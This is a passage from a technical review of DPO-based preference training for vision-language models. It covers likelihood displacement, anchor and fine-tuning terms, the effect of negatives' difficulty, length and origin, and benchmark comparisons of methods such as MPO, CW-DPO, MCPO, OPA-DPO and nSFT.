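|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7 | 21.7 | 36.7 | 35.0 |
| MM-Eureka | 34.0 | 21.3 | 44.0 | 40.0 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 30.7 | 18.7 | 41.7 | 38.0 |

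Each test uses captions for 300 photographs from MSCOCO, but MM-Eureka's scores before training differ by 10 points between the two, nearly twice C3PO's largest gain on any model. The prompt, the choice of photographs or the permitted caption length could explain the difference.

R1-Onevision has the same untrained score in both papers, but its CHAIR_S after OPA-DPO training is 40.0 in one and 36.7 in the other, so trained scores aren't comparable across the papers. The papers share several authors, but neither includes the other's method in its comparisons. Each paper's results can therefore support claims about the methods it tests, but not a ranking of RC-DPO against C3PO.

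### When the chosen trace also becomes less probable

Separating traces from answers doesn't remove DPO's other weakness, that both responses can become less probable while the loss falls. A fall in the chosen response's probability is known as likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that after DPO, the average log-probability over a whole test set fell for both chosen and rejected responses.

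The loss permits such a fall because of the shape of the logarithm, which *Rethinking DPO* describes. Similarity between the chosen and rejected responses helps explain why the fall happens. In the mathematical analysis in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), displacement arises from similarities between the network's internal representations of the two responses.

The sound and misread traces, for example, are identical until they give the height of the lamb bar, and both then continue with "10 −". Suppose the model writes this "10" with a probability of 0.95 after "reaches 7." and 0.80 after "reaches 6." At the start of training, DPO raises the score of "10" after the 7 in proportion to 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and lowers it after the 6 in proportion to 1 − 0.80 = 0.20.

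The two contexts differ by one digit, so a change in one largely carries over to the other. If 80% carries over, the score of "10" in the sound trace changes by 0.05 − 0.8 × 0.20 = −0.11, so DPO makes a correct part of the chosen trace less probable even though the labels are right. These numbers are invented, but *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) names this kind of spillover between similar responses as a possible cause of displacement.

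Closely matched pairs, such as those made by editing a good trace, are therefore more prone to the problem. Lahlou and colleagues end each pair at the faulty step, which would avoid the effect on "10" in this example because neither response would contain the later tokens.

A chosen response that starts losing probability may not recover. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three passes. With an alternative loss, SquaredPO, only 4.21% did. SquaredPO pulls a chosen response back toward its probability under the reference model, and pulls harder as the response becomes less probable.

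A lower probability for one trace can be harmless. The bar chart question has many sound traces with different wording, and the lost probability could go to those. It is harmful when the probability goes to false or meaningless text. Wang and colleagues report that vision-language models trained with DPO on large preference datasets sometimes failed to write reasonable rationales and produced gibberish.

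### Keeping the chosen trace probable

Wang and colleagues developed MPO, the loss behind the InternVL results, to prevent this. It has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{generation}}$$

The preference loss is ordinary DPO. The quality loss comes from Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) and scores each response separately. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are $\beta$ times the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, then

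$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}} = -\log\sigma(r_w - \delta) - \log\sigma(-(r_l - \delta))$$

where $\delta$ is a moving average of earlier values of $r$. The loss pushes chosen responses above this average and rejected ones below it. If all responses become less probable together, however, $\delta$ follows them down, so the quality loss offers little protection against a shared decline.

The generation loss does offer that protection. It is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, averaged over its tokens:

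$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{generation}} = -\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The generation loss initially pushes up the chosen response's log-probability less than the DPO preference loss does. With $\beta = 0.1$, the preference loss starts with a strength of 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04. The generation loss has a strength of only 1/300, or about 0.003, for a response of 300 tokens, the average for chosen responses in MMPR's answer-checked pairs. But the preference loss's push weakens as the margin grows and the generation loss's does not, so the generation loss pushes harder once the margin passes about 3.

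Wang and colleagues tested the fine-tuning term with several preference losses. They trained InternVL2-8B on pairs from M3CoT's training set and measured accuracy on M3CoT with and without a trace. The other losses in this table are cDPO and RobustDPO, which are variants of DPO that allow for wrong labels; BCO; and AOT, which compares the distributions of chosen and rejected rewards.

| Preference loss | Direct answer | With a trace | Direct answer, fine-tuning term added | With a trace, fine-tuning term added |
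|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 75.8 | 72.7 | 76.4 | 78.9 |
| cDPO | 76.2 | 76.8 | 71.6 | 74.2 |
| RobustDPO | 75.1 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 78.0 |
| BCO | 78.1 | 78.4 | 77.4 | 78.4 |
| AOT | 76.7 | 76.0 | 76.3 | 78.0 |

Before training, the model scored 59.3% with a direct answer and 57.0% with a trace. Plain DPO improved both scores, but the model still scored 3.1 points lower with a trace than with a direct answer. Adding the fine-tuning term raised accuracy with a trace by 6.2 points, putting it 2.5 points above accuracy with a direct answer. Pang and colleagues saw a similar improvement on text-only mathematics problems when they added a fine-tuning term to DPO.

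Wang and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning term is key to better reasoning with traces. Their results support this for plain DPO, but not for every preference loss. Adding the term improved accuracy with a trace relative to accuracy with a direct answer in all five cases, but accuracy with a trace itself rose in only three. It stayed the same for BCO, which already reached 78.4% without the term, and fell by 2.6 points for cDPO.

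TR-DPO, a DPO variant that updates the reference model every few steps, reached 75.9% with a direct answer but only 66.8% with a trace. Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to keep the reference model frozen.

The benefit of MPO's quality loss is less clear. On M3CoT, MPO scored 79.1% with a trace, and DPO plus the fine-tuning term scored 78.9%. After training on the whole MMPR dataset, MPO was better on five of eight benchmarks, including MathVista (67.0 against 66.4), and worse on three. The simpler combination of DPO and fine-tuning accounts for most of the gain. Even so, *Skywork R1V2* (2025) uses the full three-part loss to train a multimodal reasoning model, with a reward model to guide the training.

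C3PO's anchor follows an idea from *mDPO* (2024), which adapts DPO to models that take images. For a chosen trace with log-ratio $\rho$, the anchor loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho - \delta)$, and the method adds a corresponding term for the whole chosen response. Fang and colleagues fix $\delta$ at zero, so the anchor penalizes a shared decline in log-ratios that MPO's moving average would largely offset.

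The anchor term in *mDPO* encourages the chosen response's reward to be positive but doesn't force it to be, although the paper describes it as doing so. With $\beta = 0.1$, the anchor loss is 0.69 at a log-ratio of 0, 0.74 at −1 and 1.31 at −10. A small decline in the log-ratio raises this loss only slightly, and a large enough decrease in the other loss terms can outweigh the increase.

When Fang and colleagues removed the anchor, CHAIR_S for Orsta-R1 rose from 35.3 to 37.7, a difference of about seven captions. The anchor therefore seems useful, but this ablation measures hallucination, not whether removing the anchor made the chosen traces less probable.

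RC-DPO's loss has neither an anchor nor a fine-tuning term. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RC}}$ can raise the probability of the right answer after the chosen trace, but it doesn't directly prevent the trace itself from becoming less probable. Tracking the log-probability of the chosen traces during training would show whether that happens.

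## How the difficulty, length and origin of the negatives change what is learned

A model can learn different things from different rejected traces, even when the loss and the chosen traces are the same. A rejected trace, or negative, may be obviously bad or only slightly wrong, and it may be longer or shorter than the chosen one. It may come from the model being trained or from another source.

### Why easy negatives can still do damage

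DPO automatically gives a pair less weight as its margin grows, from 0.50 at a margin of 0 to 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4, so easy pairs influence training less.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, argue that this brake is too weak. As training goes on, the model gives most rejected responses almost no probability. Further updates on those responses push probability towards whatever output was already most likely, which makes the model overconfident. They call this the squeezing effect.

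The effect comes from the way a model turns scores into probabilities. If an update lowers the log-probability of a rejected token $l$, the score of each token $t$ changes in proportion to

$$\pi_\theta(t) - \mathbb{1}[t = l]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[t = l]$ is 1 for the rejected token and 0 for all others. The rejected token's score falls, and every other token's score rises by its current probability, so the most probable token gains most.

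Suppose that a model is partway through a rejected trace and about to write the height of the lamb bar. It usually misreads the bar as 6, and the rejected trace gives an absurd 2. One update on the 2 alone has this effect:

| Next number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (the usual misreading) | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 7 (correct) | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.099 | 0.070 |
| 2 (rejected) | 0.001 | 0.0002 |

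The 2 already had almost no probability, so lowering it frees almost none. But the update still changes the other scores, and the model assigns more probability to its misreading.

Squeezing doesn't happen at the first token where two traces differ. The text before that token is the same in both, so raising the chosen token's probability adds the opposite change, $-\pi_\theta(t)$, and the two changes cancel. Squeezing happens later in the rejected trace, where no chosen token follows the same text. Ending each pair at the faulty step, as Lahlou and colleagues do, should therefore limit it.

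The paper's abstract describes easy negatives as having large gradients despite a negligible loss. This is misleading for DPO as a whole because the weight formula still holds, and at a margin of 4 the loss and the weight are both about 0.02. However, the moderately easy pairs that Zhang, Cai and colleagues point to have weights from 0.20 down to 0.01, which can add up when there are many such pairs. If 90 pairs in a batch have a margin of 2 and 10 have a margin of 0, the easy pairs have a combined weight of 10.7 and the hard ones only 5.0.

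Every pair also starts with a weight of 0.50, even if the reference model would almost never generate the rejected trace. This is probably the bigger weakness in DPO's protection.

### Smoothing the model, then cooling the easy pairs

The remedy that Zhang, Cai and colleagues propose, Cooling-Weighted DPO (CW-DPO), has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on good responses $y^+$, with an extra term for bad ones $y^-$:

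$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stage 1}} = -\log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \lambda\max\left(0,\; C + \log\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\right)$$

The extra term is positive only while the bad response has a log-probability above $-C$. It pushes the log-probability down to that level and then stops, whereas DPO's push never stops completely. The formula therefore limits how probable bad responses can be and sets no lower limit, which is the opposite of the paper's description of the term as keeping them from becoming too improbable.

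The second stage is DPO from the resulting model, with a cooling weight $w_c$ on the rejected side:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stage 2}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\Delta_w - w_c\,\Delta_l\right]\right), \qquad w_c = \sigma\left(\frac{\bar\ell(y_l) - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the usual log-ratios, $\bar\ell(y_l)$ is the average log-probability per token of the rejected response, and $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ and $\tau$ are constants. With the illustrative values $\ell_{\text{floor}} = -3$ and $\tau = 1$, a rejected response averaging −1 per token gets a cooling weight of 0.88, and one averaging −6 gets 0.05. Unlike DPO's own weight, this one depends on how probable the response is now.

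Cooling also changes the push on the chosen response. With $\beta = 0.1$ and log-ratios of +2 for the chosen response and −30 for the rejected one, ordinary DPO has a margin of 3.2 and gives both responses a weight of 0.04. A cooling weight of 0.05 shrinks the margin to 0.35, which raises the chosen response's weight to 0.41 and lowers the rejected one's to 0.02. For easy pairs, CW-DPO therefore comes close to fine-tuning on the chosen response.

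The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B on COCO image captions, using three quarters of them for the first stage and one quarter for the second. GPT-4o made the rejected captions by slightly changing the chosen ones. CIDEr measures how closely a model's captions match captions written by people.

| Training | CIDEr on COCO | MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128.8 | 70.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 136.5 | 71.8 |
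| Ordinary DPO | 136.9 | 71.1 |
| CW-DPO | 142.6 | 74.6 |
| CW-DPO without the smoothed first stage | 137.6 | 71.8 |
| CW-DPO without the second stage | 140.7 | 72.9 |
| CW-DPO with a constant cooling weight | 141.5 | 73.6 |
| CW-DPO without filtering of very easy negatives | 137.4 | 73.4 |

The first stage matters most. Replacing the adaptive cooling weight with a constant lowers CIDEr by only 1.1 points and MMMU by 1.0, so the part of the method most closely tied to the theory contributes little.

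The last row is better evidence that easy negatives are harmful. Including the very easy negatives led to worse captions than no preference training, although the MMMU score was slightly higher. The result is hard to interpret because the paper's step-by-step algorithm has no separate filter.

In another experiment, Zhang, Cai and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with CW-DPO on 10,000 simple examples. Ordinary DPO often gave the top token more than 80% of the probability, compared with 50–60% for CW-DPO. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.12 to 0.25 with DPO but stayed between 0.08 and 0.10 with CW-DPO. The paper reports the same CIDEr score for CW-DPO in this experiment as in the main one, despite the different training data, so its figures need some caution. The figures also come from captions, which are much shorter than most reasoning traces.

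Negatives can also be too hard. In RC-DPO, for example, deleting 20% of a trace's words to make the negative worked better than deleting fewer or more.

### How a model can learn length instead of correctness

In MMPR's answer-checked pairs, the chosen responses average 300.0 tokens and the rejected ones 350.5. The rejected responses are probably longer partly because Wang and colleagues counted responses that never reached a final answer as wrong. The longest rejected response has 4,097 tokens, about twice as many as the longest chosen one. In MMPR's image-blind pairs, the chosen responses are longer on average, with 211.4 tokens compared with 171.2 for the rejected ones.

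DPO training can lower the loss by using such length differences, because a log-ratio is a sum over tokens. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.1, in good and bad traces alike. With the average lengths of the answer-checked pairs, the chosen log-ratio is −30.0 and the rejected one is −35.05. At $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.5, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47, although the model has learned nothing about which trace is right. In the image-blind pairs, raising every token's log-probability has the same effect.

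A model can also learn a habit of writing short or long traces. It ends a response with a special end token, and DPO can favor short traces by making that token more probable early in the response. The model might then stop before it has checked a reading.

One kind of pair in MMPR favors shorter responses and the other favors longer ones, but these effects may not cancel out because the prompts differ. The answer-checked questions ask for reasoning and a final answer in a fixed format, while the open questions come without extra instructions. A model could learn to write briefly after one kind of prompt and at length after the other.

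Some preference for shorter traces may be justified, since rambling or repetitive traces are often wrong. To test whether a model has learned more than this preference, a developer could check whether correct traces still have higher log-ratios than wrong traces of the same length.

The 90-token limit in LLaVA-Reasoner's DPO training removes much of the problem of unequal length. If both traces have at least 90 tokens, they contribute the same number of terms to the loss, and neither contributes an end token. But the traces cluster around 100 tokens, so the limit also cuts off many final answers and any errors near the end. *VaPR* avoids the problem before training by making rejected responses that closely match the chosen ones in length.

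### When shorter traces are the goal

Preference pairs can also be used to train a model to write shorter traces. *MCPO* (Yang, Shu and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and its 4-billion-parameter version. Both traces in each pair lead to the right answer. The rejected trace is the model's original, and the chosen one is a copy with some steps removed.

To avoid removing visual content, the researchers measure how much each step $S_i$ depends on the image:

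$$\text{NCMI}(S_i) = \overline{\log p}(S_i \mid v, q, S_{<i}) - \overline{\log p}(S_i \mid v_\varnothing, q, S_{<i})$$

The bars mark averages over the step's tokens, $S_{<i}$ stands for the earlier steps, and $v_\varnothing$ is the visual input with all values set to zero. A program replaces steps that score below a threshold with a marker for skipped text. The threshold adapts to each trace, and the program removes more steps when the scores vary widely.

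With invented scores of 1.2 for reading the beef bar, 1.0 for reading the lamb bar and 0 for the subtraction, the threshold is about 0.66, so the program keeps the two readings and deletes "10 − 7 = 3". Deleting the subtraction does no harm on this chart, because the model can subtract without writing it down. On a problem with a long calculation, the same rule could delete reasoning that the model needs. A purely logical step can be necessary, but the paper treats steps that don't depend on the image as redundant or possibly hallucinated.

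The researchers used 860 questions for training. They first fine-tuned the model on the shortened traces and then applied a preference loss that averages log-probabilities over tokens, so the number of terms gives neither trace an advantage. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model were:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 72.2 | 71.4 | 1,188 | 362 |
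| ScienceQA | 50.3 | 49.9 | 553 | 230 |
| MMMU | 53.1 | 53.3 | 2,906 | 1,153 |
| MMStar | 62.7 | 62.3 | 949 | 545 |

Traces became 43% to 70% shorter with little change in average accuracy. On MMMU, however, accuracy rose from 40.6% to 49.1% on hard questions and fell from 53.2% to 49.0% on medium ones.

Most of the shortening doesn't need rejected traces. Fine-tuning on the shortened traces alone cut MathVista traces to 554 tokens, with 71.9% accuracy, and the preference stage cut them further to about 360. The preference stage can also shorten traces too much. When the researchers froze the numerical representation of the skip marker, traces shrank to 106 tokens and accuracy dropped to 52.0%.

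MCPO has a second safeguard for visual content, an extra loss term that compares the two traces with the image removed. The evidence that this term helps is weak. The paper states that giving it a small weight produces the highest average accuracy, but the reported results average 59.3% over the four benchmarks without the term and 59.2% with it. Accuracy probably held up more because of the choice of which steps to delete.

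### Whether the model could have written the response

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that DPO's success depends largely on where the responses come from. They count a response as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability, whoever wrote it. This definition is looser than requiring the response to be sampled from the model being trained.

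Their theoretical argument concerns the chosen response. The objective behind DPO penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model, and the penalty grows with

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

If the reference model gave a response zero probability, any positive probability in the trained model would make this sum infinite, so the trained model could never learn to write that response.

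Language models never give a response a probability of exactly zero, but the probability can be too low for training to raise it far enough. Suppose that a chosen trace by another model contains ten words that the reference model would write with a probability of 0.0001 each, and that training raises each to 0.01. That alone gives a log-ratio of 46 and, at $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 4.6. The pair's weight falls to 0.01, so it has almost no further effect, even though the model would still write all ten words with a probability of only $10^{-20}$.

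OPA-DPO, short for On-Policy Alignment DPO, deals with this in four steps:

1. LLaVA-1.5 answers 4,800 questions from RLAIF-V.
2. GPT-4V finds hallucinations in the responses and corrects them with as few changes as possible.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model on the corrected responses and on RLAIF-V's preferred ones, which makes both more probable. The result becomes the reference model.
4. They run DPO with those responses as the chosen ones and the model's original responses as the rejected ones. The loss also includes a comparison with a partly masked image and an anchor for the chosen responses.

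The table shows the percentage of responses with hallucinations on two benchmarks, AMBER and Object HalBench:

| Training | 7B, AMBER | 7B, Object HalBench | 13B, AMBER | 13B, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 55.7 | 31.8 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuning only (step 3) | 23.2 | 28.0 | 21.4 | 31.3 |
| DPO only (step 4) | 22.6 | 23.0 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| Both | 11.6 | 13.0 | 12.8 | 16.3 |

Using both steps clearly works best, but the results don't support the claim that DPO can hardly learn from off-policy data. For the 7-billion-parameter model, DPO lowered the AMBER rate by 12.1 points without the fine-tuning and 11.6 points after it, so the effects of the two steps roughly added up. Only the larger model's AMBER results fit the theory well, where DPO lowered the rate by 4.3 points on its own and 8.6 after fine-tuning.

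Yang, Luo and colleagues also found that DPO without fine-tuning barely changed the probability of 200 heavily corrected responses, as the theory predicts. Yet the same training cut the smaller model's hallucinations on AMBER by a third. This is probably because the model learned from the rejected responses, which contained its own errors, though the masked-image comparison may also have contributed. The full method also reduced the descriptions' coverage of the objects in AMBER's images from 51.6% to 47.9%.

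Pairs that other models write or edit can work too. In *VaPR*, GPT-4o's edits improved all three 7-billion-parameter models, and in *PORT*, random digits worked better than the model's own altered steps. An edit leaves most of a response unchanged, so an edited negative can still be fairly probable under the reference model even if that model didn't produce it. *VaPR*'s chosen responses also come from LLaVA-1.5's training data, and Yang, Luo and colleagues count such responses as on-policy for the model that trained on them. LLaVA-1.5 gained more than the two Qwen models, though the Qwen models were stronger and had less room to improve.

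A preference pair needs a chosen trace that the model can learn to write and a rejected trace containing an error that the model would make. Traces from other sources can meet either requirement, and the model's own trace fails the second if it contains no error.

### Pairs that the model writes from better and worse views

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P2-DPO*, want both responses to come from the model and the difference between them to come from the image. They start from cases in which the model's attention is on the right part of the image but the answer is still wrong. In such cases, they argue, the model is close to a correct answer and can be its own teacher. The method builds two kinds of pair:

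| Pair | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Focus and enhance | From the image plus an enlarged crop of the region with most attention | From the image with that region partly erased |
| Visual robustness | From the clear image, with extra emphasis on what distinguishes it from a noisy copy | From the noisy copy |

For the bar chart, the crop might show the top of the lamb bar, so the model reads 7. With that region erased, it might guess 8.

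The extra emphasis works during generation. At each step, the program computes token scores for the clear and the noisy image and samples from

$$(1+\lambda)\,s_{\text{clear}}(t) - \lambda\,s_{\text{noisy}}(t)$$

where $t$ must be among the tokens that are plausible with the clear image. If 7 scores 5 with the clear image and 3 with the noisy one, while 8 scores 4 with both, then $\lambda = 1$ gives 7 a score of 7 and leaves 8 at 4. The gap between them grows from 1 to 3.

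Zhang, Li and colleagues describe these pairs as on-policy by definition, because the model writes every response. But their own criterion also requires that the model be reasonably likely to produce the response from the original image and the ordinary prompt, and a response written with part of the image erased may not meet it. A filter helps with this, and helps control the pairs' difficulty, by keeping a pair only if both responses are fluent and the gap between their log-probabilities lies within a set range.

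Their theoretical case against off-policy data is overstated. A pair's weight starts at 0.50 even if the chosen response has almost no probability under the reference model, and it can collapse only later, as in the example with ten rare words. They argue instead that such a response has an enormous log-ratio, which drives the weight to zero.

### Teaching the same mistakes without a rejected response

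A model can also learn from the information in a rejected response through ordinary fine-tuning. Zhu, Wang and colleagues call their version negative supervised fine-tuning (nSFT) in *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* (CVPR 2025).

The model answers a question, then GPT-4 or a simple program compares the response with the annotated one and writes new questions and answers about each mistake. GPT-4's prompt includes a list of common visual errors. If the model calls a travel book a recipe book, the training data gains "Is this a travel book? Yes" and "Is this a recipe book? No". For the misread chart, it could gain "Does the lamb bar reach 6? No, it reaches 7." The model trains on these additions and on the annotated response. This training doesn't directly lower the probability of the rejected response, so it can't cause squeezing the way DPO does.

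Zhu and colleagues compared nSFT with plain fine-tuning and three DPO methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. GT-DPO uses annotated responses as the chosen side and the model's own as the rejected side. In SIMA, the model writes and ranks both responses. SeVa uses the model's responses to noisy images as the rejected side. Each experiment used 10,000 examples from one dataset. The table adds up each method's gains over the starting model on eight benchmarks, with one of them rescaled to 0–100:

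| Method | OCRVQA (book covers) | TextCaps (short captions) | LLaVA-150k (long responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.1 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| GT-DPO | 2.3 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| SIMA | 8.9 | 9.2 | 13.3 |
| SeVa | 11.6 | 13.4 | 8.3 |
| nSFT | 14.4 | 16.2 | 18.7 |

SIMA and SeVa, in which the model writes both responses, beat GT-DPO on every dataset. This supports using on-policy pairs, although the methods differ in other ways.

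The success of nSFT suggests that much of a rejected response's value comes from the information it gives about the model's mistakes. Leaving out the list of visual errors removed most of the gain on three of four benchmarks, while leaving out the annotated responses made little difference. But nSFT also benefits from new training text written by GPT-4, which the DPO methods lack. Some of that text is yes-or-no questions, the format used by POPE, one of the eight benchmarks.

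Part of DPO's advantage over plain fine-tuning comes from keeping the model close to its starting point, not from the rejected responses. In a smaller experiment, Zhu and colleagues tested fine-tuning with an added penalty for moving away from the starting model. Summed over three benchmarks, plain fine-tuning scored 1.8 points below the starting model, fine-tuning with the penalty scored 0.4 points above it, and DPO scored 1.8 points above it. The penalty prevented the drop but improved little on the starting model. Comparisons of DPO with plain fine-tuning, including *VaPR*'s, may therefore overstate what the rejected responses add, but these results don't suggest that they add nothing.

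DPO and nSFT also seem to correct errors differently. When asked about the color of a computer's desktop, the original model gave "White" a score of 20.65 and "Red" 20.29. DPO lowered "White" to 19.72 and left "Red" almost unchanged, while nSFT raised "Red" to 21.33 and left "White" almost unchanged. On all three datasets, one of the DPO methods did best on the ten worst responses. This is consistent with DPO mainly suppressing bad outputs, although ten responses is a very small sample.

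None of these experiments used reasoning traces. A model that learns to answer "Does the lamb bar reach 6?" correctly may still wrongly write 6 in the middle of a longer trace.

### Changing only the rejected side

The clearest comparison of kinds of negatives keeps the model, the questions and the chosen responses fixed. The three DPO methods in the nSFT paper share a model and a source of questions, but their chosen responses differ. The DropoutNTP swap kept the prompts and chosen responses from RLAIF-V, and Pi and colleagues compared rejected responses generated from clear images with those generated from noisy ones. Those tests measured hallucination and general question answering. *PORT* compared different wrong steps paired with the same true steps, but it didn't use images.

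Even a test of this kind on visual reasoning traces would leave a problem of interpretation, because difficulty, length and origin tend to change together:

| Rejected trace | Difficulty | Length | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own wrong trace | Varies | Often longer than the chosen one | The model, with the normal input |
| Ending written without the image | Easy if the ending needs the image | Often shorter | The model, with a changed input |
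| Edited copy of the chosen trace | Hard if the error is plausible | Nearly equal | Mostly the writer of the chosen trace |

If edited copies of the chosen traces work better as negatives than the model's own wrong traces, the reason could be their closer wording, their equal length or the kind of error they contain. To separate these explanations, a developer could keep only the model's own wrong traces that are about as long as the chosen ones, then train one copy of the model with the most probable of them as negatives and another with the least probable. This would test the effect of difficulty while holding length and origin nearly constant.
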